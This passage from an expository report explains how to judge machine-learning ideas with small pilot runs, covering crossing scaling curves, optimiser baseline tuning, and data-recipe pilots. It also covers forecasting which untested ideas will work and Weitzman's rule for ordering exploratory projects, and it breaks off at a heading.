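where R_old and R_new are the two reducible losses. The lead's current method has a reducible loss of 1.0 at 10²¹ FLOP and an exponent of 0.05. If a new method gets 0.95 with the same compute, its gain is (1/0.95)²⁰, or about 2.8. The total loss has fallen by less than 2%, from 2.70 to 2.65, but the old method would need almost three times the compute to match it.

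Small errors in loss also become large errors in estimated compute. With a scaling exponent of 0.05, a 2% change in loss changes the estimated compute by about 40%, according to *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales* (Qiu, Chen and colleagues, 2025). A slightly under-tuned baseline can therefore make a useless method look very good.

The measured gain also depends on the unit of compute. FlashAttention reorganises one of a language model's main calculations so that the chip spends less time moving data. Sanderson and colleagues measured a gain of 1.00 to 1.06 in FLOP, but on the larger of their two models FlashAttention cut training time from 484 minutes to 320. The lead pays by the hour, so for her the gain is about 1.5.

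### When the curves cross

Suppose the old method's reducible loss is 1.0 × x^−0.05 and the new method's is 1.1 × x^−0.06, where x is compute relative to the pilot. In the pilot, the new method's reducible loss is 10% higher. Its gain is (1/1.1)²⁰, or 0.15, so the old method could match it with 15% of the compute. Most teams would drop the new method after this result. But its loss falls faster with compute, and it overtakes the old method when x^0.01 = 1.1, at about 14,000 times the pilot's compute.

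| Compute relative to the pilot | Old method's reducible loss | New method's reducible loss | Compute-equivalent gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.000 | 1.100 | 0.15 |
| 100 | 0.794 | 0.834 | 0.37 |
| 10,000 | 0.631 | 0.633 | 0.94 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.501 | 0.480 | 2.4 |

The crossing moves to about 190 million times the pilot's compute if the exponents differ by 0.005 instead of 0.01, and to about 117 times if they differ by 0.02. The lead's million-hour run is about 14,000 times larger than a pilot of 73 GPU-hours. The new method's gain in that run would be 0.39 with an exponent of 0.055, 1.0 with 0.06 and 6.7 with 0.07. She would need to know the exponent to within a few thousandths to choose correctly.

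That is hard to do with small runs. Suppose she adds a second pair of runs at 100 times the pilot's compute. If noise makes the new method's reducible loss there 1% too high, she would estimate that the crossing comes at about 190,000 times the pilot's compute. If noise makes it 1% too low, she would estimate about 2,500 times.

A single small pilot can therefore easily produce a false negative, rejecting a method that would have won at full size. It can also produce a false positive if the method that leads in the pilot has the lower exponent. The lead can watch the gain, but she can't fix this problem by trusting an extrapolated crossing. In the table, the gain rises from 0.15 to 0.37 well before the curves meet, which is a reason to test one more size but not yet to do the full run.

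In *Optimizer Memory Schedules for Outscaling the Overtraining Axis*, Everett and Qiu (2026) found a real change in the ranking of methods as training got longer. They compared four optimisers, the rules that turn a model's errors into changes to its parameters. AdamW is the usual choice, Muon and SOAP are newer, and ADANA is a variant that draws on a longer stretch of past updates as training goes on. At about 20 tokens per parameter, the ratio used for Chinchilla, ADANA was well behind Muon and SOAP. When they trained the smallest model, with 51 million parameters, for up to 256 times as long, ADANA overtook Muon and nearly caught SOAP.

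Over most of that range, Muon and SOAP kept a roughly constant gain over AdamW, while ADANA's gain kept growing. A laboratory that ran all its pilots at the usual ratio would have ranked ADANA too low for a much longer training run. But the largest model had only 253 million parameters, so ADANA's advantage may not carry over to large models.

### Tuning the baseline

Research on optimisers also shows how often an apparent gain comes from a weak baseline. Papers proposing new optimisers have commonly claimed that they train models 1.4 to 2 times as fast as AdamW. In *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025) compared eleven optimisers, including AdamW, on models with 0.1 to 1.2 billion parameters, using one to eight times Chinchilla's ratio of data to parameters. For models of up to about half a billion parameters, they adjusted one hyperparameter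 at a time until no such change helped.

Many of the earlier papers had used AdamW with settings taken from GPT-3. Wen and colleagues found that changing only the learning rate in those settings could make a 100-million-parameter model train twice as fast. When they tuned every optimiser well, none was more than 1.4 times as fast as AdamW, and at 1.2 billion parameters the best were only about 1.1 times as fast.

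To measure an optimiser's speed relative to AdamW, they fitted a curve of AdamW's loss against training data at each model size. They used the curve to calculate how much data AdamW would need to match the other optimiser's loss, then divided by the amount the other optimiser had used. This is a compute-equivalent gain counted in tokens, and it ignores the extra calculation that Muon and SOAP do at each step. Good software can keep this overhead below 10%, but even nearly 10% would cancel most of a 1.1-fold gain.

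Giving both methods the same settings isn't fair. The Lion optimiser worked best with a weight decay (a steady pull of the parameters towards zero) of about 0.6, and AdamW with about 0.1. The ranking of optimisers could also change several times within a run as the learning rate fell, so a team that compared half-finished runs might pick the worse method.

Researchers still disagree about whether Muon's advantage shrinks as models grow. Wen and colleagues fitted curves to 16 runs and predicted that Muon would do slightly worse than AdamW at 7 billion parameters. Qiu and colleagues argue that the larger models in such studies were trained with poor settings. They worked out how each optimiser's learning rate should change with the model's width and depth, and reduced weight decay as width grew. Muon, SOAP and the related optimiser Shampoo then kept a gain of about 1.4 from 190 million to 1.4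 billion parameters. The gain quickly vanished when they used the same settings at every size. Muon's gain at the largest size fell below 1.1 when they used a scaling rule that suits AdamW.

Wen and colleagues fitted a formula for the best settings at each model size instead of reusing their small-model settings. They checked it with a full search at 1.2 billion parameters, where the formula's settings came within 0.003 of the best loss. But they did that search only for AdamW, so Muon's settings may have been worse. The two teams also used different batch sizes and amounts of data, which may partly explain their disagreement. Before either study appeared, the Chinese company Moonshot had trained its trillion-parameter Kimi K2 with a version of Muon. That shows the method works at large scale, but one model can't show how much compute it saves.

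When a gain shrinks as models get larger, the lead should check the training settings before blaming the method. Qiu and colleagues did this by doubling and halving the learning rate and weight decay of their larger models. None of the changes lowered the loss, so the settings were probably close to optimal.

### How much tuning is enough

Very small models need far more tuning than most teams give them. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie and colleagues fitted scaling laws to models with 4 to 34 million parameters and tested them on models with up to 268 million. With 4 random hyperparameter configurations at each size, no law was visible, and with 16 the points were still too noisy to show one. With 64, a law appeared but gave poor forecasts. With 256, its forecasts were accurate.

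Results depend less on the choice of configuration as models grow. The share of configurations that came within 0.1 bits per character (a measure of loss) of the best possible result rose from 7.9% at 4 million parameters to 28.1% at 134 million. To have a 95% chance of finding at least one such configuration, a team would need about 37 random tries at the smaller size and 10 at the larger.

Lourie's team also worked out how fast more tries should help. The expected gap between the best loss found and the best possible loss shrinks roughly as

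M^(−2/h)

where M is the number of tries and h is the effective number of hyperparameters, meaning the number of independent directions in which the settings matter. If 100 tries are enough when h is 2, about 14 will do when h is 1, but about 860 are needed when h is 3. In their experiments h fell towards 1 as models grew. (The formula leaves out random variation between runs.)

The models that need the most tuning also take the least compute to train. If data grows in step with parameters, compute grows with the square of model size. One run with a billion parameters therefore uses about as much compute as 64 runs at 134 million, 1,024 at 34 million or 65,536 at 4 million. A team that skips a single billion-parameter run frees enough compute for a very thorough search at the small sizes.

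### Pre-norm against post-norm

Lourie's team tested their approach on the question of where a transformer should apply normalisation, which took the field almost three years to settle. A transformer, the design behind most language models, is a stack of blocks, each of which adds its output to its input. Normalisation layers keep the numbers passing through the stack in a stable range. The original 2017 transformer applied them after each addition (post-norm). Most later models apply them at the start of each block (pre-norm), which makes training more stable.

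The team trained both designs at 4, 34 and 134 million parameters. They tried 128 configurations of pre-norm at each size, and 511, 512 and 128 of post-norm, which is harder to tune. Tuning the designs equally meant getting both close to their best, which took about four times as many tries for post-norm at the two smaller sizes. The whole test used about as much compute as five runs of a billion-parameter model. On the lead's chips it would take roughly 2,500 GPU-hours at 25% utilisation, or 0.25% of her budget, though small models often run at lower utilisation.

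Before comparing the designs, the team ran four checks.

- **Tuning.** The best losses from a thorough random search should follow a known statistical pattern. Both designs showed it, but post-norm did so only among its very best configurations.
- **Sensitivity.** Good configurations became much more common as pre-norm models grew. For post-norm the change was slight, and many configurations stayed stuck at a clearly worse loss.
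- **Abilities.** Models with the same loss got similar scores on simple tasks whichever design they used, so the team could compare the designs by loss alone.
- **Held-out size.** Curves fitted at 4 and 34 million parameters predicted the 134-million-parameter results very well for pre-norm and reasonably well for post-norm.

Pre-norm had lower loss than post-norm for the same compute across the sizes tested. Which design was predicted to do better at much larger sizes depended on an assumption about irreducible loss. Pre-norm stayed ahead by a growing margin when the team made both designs share one irreducible loss, but when each design had its own, the curves crossed and post-norm eventually had the lower loss.

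The small runs can't show which assumption is right, because their losses are still far above the floor. Fits to different samples of runs gave very different floors, even though the curves agreed closely near the data. The crossing point in the example is just as sensitive to the floor. It would come at about 870 times the pilot's compute, instead of 14,000 times, if the new method's floor were 0.02 lower than the old one's, and at about 770,000 times if it were 0.02 higher.

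There is some reason to prefer a shared floor, because both designs learned from the same text. If the floor is the unpredictability of that text, it should not depend on where the normalisation layers go. But a fitted floor also absorbs errors in the formula, so this argument isn't decisive. Lourie's team chose pre-norm because it was easier to tune at every stage and did better where the curves were most reliable. The field had already settled on pre-norm, and the team knew this, so a stronger test would be to use the method on a question that is still open.

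### Methods that pay off only at scale

Sanderson and colleagues divide new methods into compute-independent advances, which help about equally at any model size, and compute-dependent ones, which help little or do harm until models are large. They class the transformer as compute-dependent. From published figures for training compute, they estimate that it improved compute efficiency by a factor of 20 to 50 over earlier translation models. At small scales, however, an older design, the LSTM, can be more efficient, so researchers might have rejected the transformer after a small enough pilot.

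They tested the distinction by adding methods one at a time to a simple model at two sizes and training each version for 50,000 steps. They expected layer normalisation and rotary position embeddings (a way of telling the model where each token is in the text) to be compute-independent. They expected multi-query attention and sparse attention, which save memory or calculation when a model relates tokens to one another, to be compute-dependent.

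| Method | Gain at about 50 million parameters | Gain at about 110 million parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Layer normalisation | 1.84 | 1.42 |
| Rotary position embeddings | 1.87 | 1.35 |
| Both, plus FlashAttention | 3.48 | 1.80 |
| Multi-query attention | 0.67 | 0.93 |
| Sparse attention | 0.52 | 0.96 |

The two compute-dependent methods improved with size, as predicted, but the supposedly compute-independent gains shrank, and the combined gain fell by nearly half. Two sizes this close together can't show where either trend ends. The larger model's figures also conflict with Sanderson and colleagues' own formula, which should give both compute-dependent methods a gain of at least 1 because they reached a lower loss than the baseline.

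They advise using small pilots for methods that should help at every size, and running a larger test before rejecting a compute-dependent method. It is hard to tell in advance which kind a method is. They note that the compute-dependent methods all changed how the model relates tokens to one another, but warn that this may be a coincidence.

A pilot that measures only training loss can also miss the benefit that makes a method worth using. Multi-query attention did not improve training efficiency when it was introduced, but it cut the time to generate each token from 46 microseconds to 3.8. A laboratory that serves millions of users might want it even if it made training slightly less efficient. In reinforcement learning, the method that leads early may have lower maximum performance, as Khatri and colleagues found when they compared short and long answers.

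### Changes of data

Pilots are least reliable when they test a change to the training data, because loss is then no longer a good measure of ability, and task scores from small models are often too noisy to extrapolate. *Small-Scale Experiments* therefore limits its method to changes in the model.

In *DataDecide*, Magnusson, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) measured how often the results of small training runs correctly indicate which data is better for a larger model. They trained models of 14 sizes, from 4 million to 1 billion parameters, on 25 data recipes, with three random starts for each. For each pair of recipes, they checked whether the one with the higher average score on ten sets of multiple-choice questions at a small size also scored higher at a billion parameters. The rankings at 150 million parameters matched those at a billion for about 80% of pairs, compared with 50% for guessing.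 Each 150-million-parameter run takes about 2% of the compute of a billion-parameter run.

The team also tried eight ways of fitting scaling laws to several sizes, and none gave better decisions for the same compute than ranking the recipes at one size. Unlike that ranking, a fitted law can in principle predict that one recipe will overtake another. The recipes' curves often crossed, but the team found it hard to tell real crossings from noise. Extrapolation magnifies that noise, which may be why the simpler method did as well.

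An accuracy of 80% means about 60 wrong choices among the 300 pairs. Some probably matter little, because the measure counts a wrong choice between two nearly tied options the same as a serious mistake. Accuracy also depends on the task. On an easy science test, small models gave useful rankings using a hundred-thousandth of the full compute, while on a set of yes/no questions almost nothing short of the full-sized runs worked. Magnusson and colleagues raised the accuracy on two coding tests from near chance to about 80% by measuring the probability that small models assigned to the correct answer instead of counting correct answers. The same change did not help on two maths tests.

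Teams that run small pilots to compare data recipes usually train on every recipe with the same settings, but Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025) found in *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?* that the best settings depend on the data. They compared a web collection called DCLM with a version from which more of the duplicates had been removed. The original did better at one learning rate, and the more heavily deduplicated version did better at a slightly higher one.

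Tuning for every recipe would take a lot of compute. One proposed alternative is to train the small models at a very low learning rate, at most one-thirtieth of the usual rate. The models learn much less, but the ranking of the recipes becomes more stable. Across 23 recipes, the rank correlation between a 125-million-parameter model and separately tuned billion-parameter models rose above 0.95.

That result is for loss on the Pile, one fixed collection of text. This measure favors data recipes that resemble the Pile, which may not produce the models that are best at coding or math. A lead who cares about particular tasks should probably also score her small-scale data experiments on those tasks, using the probabilities the model assigns to answers where she can, and expect to get roughly one choice in five wrong.

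## Estimating the odds that an untested idea works

The pre-norm test takes roughly 2,500 GPU-hours, and the research lead has enough compute to run a test of that size on each of her ten ideas. But 400 such tests would use up her compute for the whole quarter, and her team, with help from language models, can easily think of more than 400 ideas. She has to reject most of them without testing them, so she needs a way to estimate which are likely to work.

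### Putting a number on an idea

A reasonable procedure has six steps.

1. Write down the result that will count as success, including the baseline, the model size and the smallest gain that matters.
2. Choose a comparison class, meaning a set of past ideas of the same kind, judged by roughly the same standard.
3. Start from the base rate, the share of those ideas that succeeded.
4. Adjust it for whatever is known about this idea in particular.
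5. Have several people make estimates separately, and average them before anyone discusses the idea.
6. Keep the estimate, and score it when the result comes in.

Suppose one of the lead's ideas is a new optimiser. She will count it as a success if its compute-equivalent gain over well-tuned AdamW is at least 1.2 at a billion parameters. Her laboratory has tested 18 optimisers by that standard, and one passed. The raw share is unreliable with so few cases, and it would have been zero if none had passed, so she uses

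base rate = (successes + 1) / (ideas tried + 2)

which gives 2/20, or 10%. To adjust this figure she works in odds:

new odds = old odds × P(evidence if the idea works) / P(evidence if it doesn't)

An outside team has reported good results with the optimiser on small models. The lead thinks such a report is three times as likely for an optimiser that would pass her test as for one that would fail. Her odds that it would pass therefore rise from 1:9 to 3:9, a probability of 25%. She should multiply again only for independent evidence, so a blog post about the same experiments should not change her odds.

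Three colleagues, working alone, estimate 8%, 15% and 40%. The average of the four estimates is 22%. The colleague who said 40% may know something the others don't, so it is worth discussing the estimates and then doing a second round privately.

The usual measure of such forecasts is the Brier score, the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, with success counted as 1 and failure as 0. Lower is better. A forecast of 22% scores 0.05 if the optimiser fails and 0.61 if it succeeds, while always forecasting 50% scores 0.25. A single score means very little, but the average over several dozen forecasts shows how good a team's estimates are. The lead should also test a few low-rated ideas chosen at random, because a laboratory that tests only its favourites never finds out which ideas it was wrong to reject.

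### Base rates depend on the standard

In *rTaste*, Kanke (2026) had six AI models read seven recent language-processing papers and propose 415 small experiments. The models set a threshold for each result in advance and estimated the probability of passing it. Separate agents then tried to run every experiment, and about 37% passed. Among the experiments that auditors judged sound, though, the pass rate was 25% for those proposed by GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol and 52% for those proposed by Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Opus 5.5.

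The two OpenAI models had usually set a stricter test, in which one end of the confidence interval, not just the best estimate, had to clear the threshold. In one case, four proposals tested the same hypothesis, and reviewers read all four results as supporting it. Three had set the threshold at 5 percentage points and passed, but the fourth had set it at 8 and failed.

Expert surveys are also sensitive to wording. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes a survey of AI researchers in which the median predicted date differed by more than 69 years, depending on whether they were asked about the full automation of labour or about machines that could do most human professions as well as a typical person.

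The comparison class matters just as much. In *The Judge Knows When It Knows*, Dooskin (2026) cites a finding that only 10% to 20% of expert-designed changes succeed at organisations with mature programmes of online experiments. In *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?*, Bansal, Pareja and colleagues (2026) asked three models for changes that would improve solutions to eight small machine-learning tasks. Fable 5.1's changes raised the score 88% of the time, GPT-6 Astra's 62% and Kimi K3's 52%.

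Those rates are high, but the starting solutions ranked near the middle of public leaderboards, and any improvement counted. The lead's current method is already well tuned, and she wants a gain of at least 1.2, so her base rate is probably much closer to 10%.

### How well experts judge ideas

In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) took pairs of competing ideas from conference papers, removed the results, and asked which idea had won on more benchmarks. Both ideas in a pair came from the same paper, which reduced the chance that different test conditions had decided the winner. After human checking, they had 1,585 test pairs.

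For 45 pairs about language processing, Wen and colleagues recruited panels of five researchers, most of whom had published on the topic. Each researcher spent about nine minutes on a pair. The panels' majority votes were right 48.9% of the time, no better than chance. Using only the best researcher on each topic, picked with hindsight, raised the figure to 60.0%. The team's version of GPT-4.1, fine-tuned on 6,000 older pairs and connected to a paper-search tool, was right 64.4% of the time.

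That is 29 correct answers against 22, so the test is small. A panel with a true accuracy of 60% would get 22 or fewer of the 45 questions right about one time in twelve. The result is good evidence that experts find these questions hard, but weaker evidence that they have no skill at answering them.

The tuned system scored 77% on the full set of 1,585 pairs. To see whether it relied on superficial cues, Wen and colleagues tested 289 features that the system might favour, such as complexity. On average, the system was right 81.3% of the time when the winning idea had more of the feature and 68.5% when it had less. Such cues therefore probably account for some of its accuracy, but not most of it.

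They also tested the system on 33 pairs, each matching an unpublished idea with its baseline. Researchers had spent an average of 103 hours carrying out each idea. The system correctly predicted the winner in 21 pairs (63.6%). This is less impressive than it looks because new ideas often fail. If the baseline had won 22 of the 33 comparisons, always picking it would have been more accurate.

Untuned models may have had some ability to pick the better idea, although Wen and colleagues report that they did no better than chance. GPT-4.1 scored 51.9%, but the researchers asked each model about each pair twice, with the ideas in opposite orders, and counted inconsistent answers as wrong. Choosing at random each time would score 25% under that rule.

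Human researchers did beat chance in a test with simpler experiments. In *ArchitectureIQ*, Ren, Guo and colleagues (2026) described an artificial dataset and three ways of training a small model on it, and asked which would work best. Guessing gives a score of 33%. Ten machine-learning researchers averaged 51%, and the best scored 66%. The strongest AI models scored about 76%.

The models were much better at comparing optimisers than architectures. The leading ones got 85% to 87% of the optimiser questions right. When the architecture was the only difference, most got 58% to 61%, GPT-6 Astra got 38%, and the best human got 65%. The models also often kept their original answer when Ren and colleagues swapped the dataset in a way that changed the winner, and their accuracy fell to between 46% and 50%. This is a reason for the lead to be wary of a model's prediction about any idea whose success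 depends on her particular data.

### Combining estimates

Averaging several estimates helps only to the extent that people make different mistakes. If n people's answers have an average correlation of ρ, they are worth about

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent answers. Dooskin asked 15 experts to predict the winners of real tests of web pages. Their agreement, corrected for chance, was 0.53, and the formula gives 1.8 independent experts, the same figure that Dooskin reports. They agreed with one another fairly often and still did no better than chance. (Dooskin's company, Squoosh, sells AI predictions of such tests and has a reason to make human experts look weak.)

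Kanke's results are more encouraging. Scored individually, the six models' forecasts had an average Brier score of about 0.193. The average of their six probabilities scored 0.179, matching the best single model, which nobody could have identified in advance. A forecast using only the base rate scored 0.240.

The model that proposed an experiment had read the code and searched the literature, but it predicted the result no better than a fresh copy that saw only the paper and the proposals. If people are similar, the research lead loses little accuracy by asking colleagues who had no part in an idea, and they are less likely to make the same errors as its inventor.

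A prediction market is another way to combine estimates. Traders buy and sell a contract that pays $1 if the idea meets its success criterion, so a price of 22 cents implies a probability of roughly 22%. Anyone with a better estimate can profit by trading, which moves the price. However, in the best-known markets on research results, traders bet on whether published findings in fields such as psychology and economics would replicate, which is a rather different question from whether an untested AI method will work.

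A market inside one laboratory would also have few traders, most of whom would have read the same papers. If the laboratory tested only the ideas with high prices and refunded the bets on the others, no one would learn whether the low prices were right. With ten ideas to judge, the lead can probably get most of the benefit of a market by collecting private estimates and averaging them.

### Picking the best of many candidates

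Often the lead only needs to pick a good idea from a long list, and forecasts can help her do that even if their probabilities are fairly inaccurate.

Bansal and colleagues collected 288 ideas. They asked for half to be improvements and half to be plausible changes that would make the score worse. Five models received the existing code, its score and the proposed change, and predicted the new score. The best, Claude Opus 5.5, got the direction of the change right for 82% of ideas. Its predictions had an R² of 0.49, meaning they shared about half their variation with the actual results. The worst, Kimi K3, got the direction right for 69% and had an R² of 0.13.

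An accuracy of 82% is less useful when few ideas work. Suppose 100 of the lead's 1,000 ideas would succeed, and a model correctly classifies 82% of both the good ideas and the bad ones. It would select 82 good ideas and 162 bad ones, so only about a third of its selections would work, though that is still more than three times the base rate.

For picking a single idea, Bansal and colleagues give a simple rule. If forecasts and results both follow a bell curve, the idea with the highest forecast captures on average √R² of the best idea's advantage over the average idea. The reason is that an idea whose forecast is one standard deviation above average has an expected result √R² standard deviations above average. So

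expected gain = √R² × m(n)

where m(n) is how far the best of n random draws from a bell curve lies above the mean, in standard deviations.

| Candidates | Perfect foresight | R² = 0.49 | R² = 0.13 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.16 | 0.81 | 0.42 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 1.08 | 0.55 |
| 20 | 1.87 | 1.31 | 0.67 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 1.76 | 0.90 |

Choosing an idea at random gives an expected gain of zero. A good judge choosing from 10 candidates does better than a poor judge choosing from 100, so the lead may gain more from improving her forecasts than from collecting more ideas.

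The gains are relative to the average idea, which may lower the score. If the average idea lowers it by one standard deviation, the top pick of 20 still raises it by 0.31 standard deviations with an R² of 0.49, but lowers it by 0.33 with an R² of 0.13. The rule also assumes that very large successes are as rare as a bell curve implies, and they may be more common in exploratory research.

The R² of 0.49 probably also overstates how accurate forecasts would be for the lead. Bansal and colleagues asked for bad ideas as well as good ones, which spread out the results and made them easier to predict. But they ran each idea only once, and random variation between runs limits how well even a perfect forecaster could do. R² also varied greatly by task, from 0.39 to 0.94 for Opus 5.5 and from 0.02 to 0.81 for GPT-6 Astra.

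All five models underestimated large effects. When a change raised the score by two standard deviations, Opus 5.5 had typically predicted about 1.2. The lead should still scale its forecasts down slightly, because any imperfect forecaster looks too cautious when its forecasts are compared with very large results, which are partly luck. She will know the forecast and not the result, so she needs the slope of actual effects on predicted effects. That is R² divided by the published slope of 0.61, or about 0.8, which means that a predicted gain of 1 standard deviation went with an actual gain of about 0.8 on average.

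### Whether models are getting better at this

The two studies set different tasks, so their results for untuned models, chance in 2025 and 82% in 2026, are not directly comparable. Wen and colleagues had models compare written summaries of two published methods, each tested on several benchmarks. Bansal and colleagues showed models the exact code for one change to a small program that ran for at most 15 minutes, and asked only whether the score would rise or fall. Many of the changes were also deliberate attempts to lower the score, which may be easier to recognise than the weaker of two serious proposals.

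Other results confirm that accuracy depends heavily on the test. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan, 2026) paired methods from public leaderboards. GPT-5, without tuning, picked the better method 61.1% of the time. A much smaller model, with 8 billion parameters, reached 77.1% after training on past pairs.

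To measure a trend, researchers have to give successive models the same questions. Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) did this in *TasteVal*, asking each model to predict the scores of 1,173 experiments from each one's description and the results of earlier experiments. They divided each error by the typical change between earlier scores in the same series. Repeating the last score gave an error of 0.608. They also reran 24 experiments nine times each and estimated that random variation alone would leave a perfect forecaster with an error of at least 0.211.

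The best models have closed about half of that gap, and the error has fallen by roughly 0.05 a year since GPT-4 Turbo. If the fitted curve holds, models will close 90% of the gap by late 2030. Progress is steady but much slower than the jump from chance to 82% would suggest.

### What improves a forecast

Records of past experiments make it much easier to predict whether an untested idea will work. In *Language Models as AI Research World Models*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked Claude Opus 5 to predict the effects of changes to pretraining, reinforcement learning and other parts of a model's development. They scored how well it ranked the changes, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than random. Across five sets of experiments, its average score rose from 0.51 to 0.77 when it could read the results of earlier experiments in the same set. When it chose 3 candidates out of 16, access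 to these results reduced the loss from missing the best one by 58%.

Access to records of past experiments mattered more than the choice of model. On experiments with a 100-million-parameter language model, the weakest of 13 forecasters scored 0.64 with records, while the strongest scored 0.62 without them. Making one model reason for much longer raised its score only from 0.61 to 0.65. A laboratory can therefore improve its forecasts at little expense by keeping a searchable log of every experiment, including the failures.

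The log can mislead if baselines differ between projects. Wang and colleagues describe a simple statistical method that predicted a gain from a variant of Muon because similar changes had helped in other projects. The target project already used Muon, and the variant made its model worse. Claude Opus 5 predicted that decline almost exactly, even without records.

Explanations seem to help much less. In *Predictive Credit*, Ning, Li and colleagues (2026) had a model forecast the results of 336 experiments, with and without an AI agent's explanation of why the change should work. The explanations produced no confirmed gain in accuracy. In one group of 72 experiments, they reduced the difference between repeated forecasts by 64.5%, but the average error only fell from 0.0206 to 0.0204 on a measure that runs from 0 to 1. A persuasive pitch may similarly bring a committee's members into closer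 agreement without making them more accurate.

In a separate check, Ning and colleagues gave the forecaster a note that revealed the true pattern in the data, and its average error fell from 6.4 percentage points to 3.8. A false note raised the error to 8.2. The lead should therefore ask an idea's inventor for checkable facts and give little weight to how convincing the argument sounds.

She should also widen the ranges she receives. In the largest group of experiments, the model's 80% ranges contained the actual result only about half the time.

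### Reading first, then running pilots

Foster, Al Omari and colleagues (2026), in *AI Research Preference Models*, used forecasts to choose which programs an AI agent would run. The agent had 24 hours on one chip to solve each of 20 machine-learning tasks. At each step it wrote 15 candidate programs. A research preference model, a language model that judges which candidate is most promising, compared them two at a time in a knockout tournament, and the agent ran only the winner. One version judged by reading the plans, the code and earlier results. The other also ran five-minute pilots before most of its choices.

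| Method of choosing | Final score | Hours to match random choice's final score |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 0.684 | 24 |
| By reading | 0.711 | 14.9 |
| By reading and pilots | 0.729 | 15.5 |
| By running every candidate, with the extra runs free | 0.748 | |

Reading alone captured about 42% of the gain available from running every candidate, and adding pilots raised that to about 70%. Both versions matched the unaided agent's final score in over a third less time, including the time spent on pilots. The advantage is modest and not very certain, since a run with either version had about a 59% chance of beating a run without one, and the lower end of the 95% range was barely above 50%.

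Very short pilots provided most of the benefit. In a separate test on pairs of candidates, three leading models that only read the material were right 65% to 67% of the time. Accuracy was 78.5% with five-minute pilots, 82.8% with 30-minute pilots and 84.0% with four-hour pilots. Pilots that used all the data were more reliable than those that used a sample, and dropping the learning-rate schedule to save time made the choices worse.

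The lead could copy this arrangement by having models and colleagues read several hundred proposals, running tiny pilots on the best few dozen, and reserving the 2,500-hour tests for those that pass. She may not save as much, though, because Foster and colleagues used tasks that fit on a single chip, and a tiny pilot can wrongly reject a method that works only at scale.

### Ideas that change what is measured

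Ranking ideas by their chance of success also favours the obvious ones. The experiments that Kanke's models ranked first passed 47% of the time, against 29% for those they ranked last. But the models mostly ranked their ideas in the order they wrote them, starting with obvious follow-ups. Less obvious experiments that went beyond the original paper passed less often, although auditors judged them sound, valuable and new at least as often as the rest.

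Very few of the ideas in these tests were radical. Kanke's reviewers classed about 5% of the experiments as opening a new direction. Jaffe and Sherburn found no structural component that was new to the literature in 540 final submissions by AI models, or in about 1,600 further experiments from the most successful runs. They gave every participant a fixed problem, so their test does not cover the choice of problem.

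The main limit of this evidence is that it concerns changes scored on existing measures. Some of the most valuable ideas make the old measure less relevant, so a correct forecast about that measure can still lead to the wrong decision. Suppose someone had asked a forecaster in early 2024 whether the methods behind OpenAI's o1 would lower its pretraining loss below GPT-4o's. The correct answer was no, because the two models had the same loss, but o1 was much more capable.

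## Calculating what exploration is worth

Once the research lead has estimated an idea's chance of working, she still has to decide whether to fund it. Ranking projects by their chance of success times their payoff, minus their cost, undervalues exploratory bets because it treats each project as the only one she could run. It ignores her option to stop and go back to scaling if an idea fails.

Suppose her larger run costs $2 million and will certainly be worth $10 million to the laboratory. An exploratory project also costs $2 million, but it has a 10% chance of being worth $50 million and is otherwise worth nothing. She can pay for a second project after seeing the result of the first, and she will use only the better result. The table gives her options in millions of dollars.

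| Plan | Calculation | Expected net payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Explore only | 0.1 × 50 − 2 | 3.0 |
| Scale only | 10 − 2 | 8.0 |
| Scale, then explore | 0.1 × 50 + 0.9 × 10 − 4 | 10.0 |
| Explore, then scale if the idea fails | 0.1 × (50 − 2) + 0.9 × (10 − 4) | 10.2 |

A lead who ranks the projects by expected payoff, 8 against 3, and does only the larger run ends up 2.2 below the best plan. Trying both projects and keeping the better result would recover most of that loss. Exploring first adds only 0.2, because it gives her a 10% chance of not having to pay for the larger run.

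The fallback also lowers the chance of success at which an exploratory project is worth trying. The project would need a chance above 20% to beat scaling if she could fund only one of them, but anything above 4.8% is enough if she can explore first and then fall back on scaling.

### Weitzman's rule

Comparing every possible order soon becomes impractical, since ten projects can go in 3.6 million orders. Weitzman (1979), in *Optimal Search for the Best Alternative*, found a much quicker method. It gives each project a reservation value, the sure payoff at which a decision-maker is indifferent between taking it and paying to try the project. This is the z that solves

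cost = expected value of max(payoff − z, 0)

The right-hand side is the average amount by which the project would beat z, counting shortfalls as zero because she would keep z instead. The rule has three steps.

1. Calculate z for every project.
2. Try the project with the highest z.
3. Stop if the best payoff in hand exceeds every remaining z. Otherwise, return to step 2.

For the larger run, 2 = 10 − z, so z is 8. For the exploratory project, 2 = 0.1 × (50 − z), so z is 30. The lead therefore explores first. If the idea pays 50 she stops, and if it fails she does the larger run. If a project costs c, pays u with probability p or else nothing, and has a positive expected net payoff, the equation simplifies to

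z = u − c/p

Weitzman proved that, under several assumptions, no other plan has a higher expected payoff. The rule tends to put long shots early. Payoffs below z don't affect a project's place in the order, because the only reason to try it now is the chance of a result good enough to end the search. If two all-or-nothing projects have the same expected net gain, the rule puts the one less likely to succeed first.

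In Weitzman's example, a company can develop either of two technologies. Alpha costs 15 and saves 100 or 55 with equal probability. Omega costs 20, takes twice as long, and saves 240 with probability 0.2 or else nothing. At an interest rate of 10% per period, alpha alone has an expected net value of 55.5 and omega alone 19.7. But omega has the higher reservation value (58.0 against 55.8), and starting with omega is worth slightly more than starting with alpha (56.3 against 55.9).

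Ranking projects by how much each would add to the fallback on average can give the wrong order. In an example from *The Gittins Index* (Scully and Terenin, 2025), the decision-maker already has a payoff of 10 and can try two projects that cost 1 each. The first pays 14 half the time, for an average gain of 1 after its cost. The second pays 18 a fifth of the time, for an average gain of 0.6. Yet starting with the second gives an average of 11.4 overall, compared with 11.3 for starting with the first. The reservation values, 12 for the first project and 13 for the second, give the correct order.

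### What a pilot is worth

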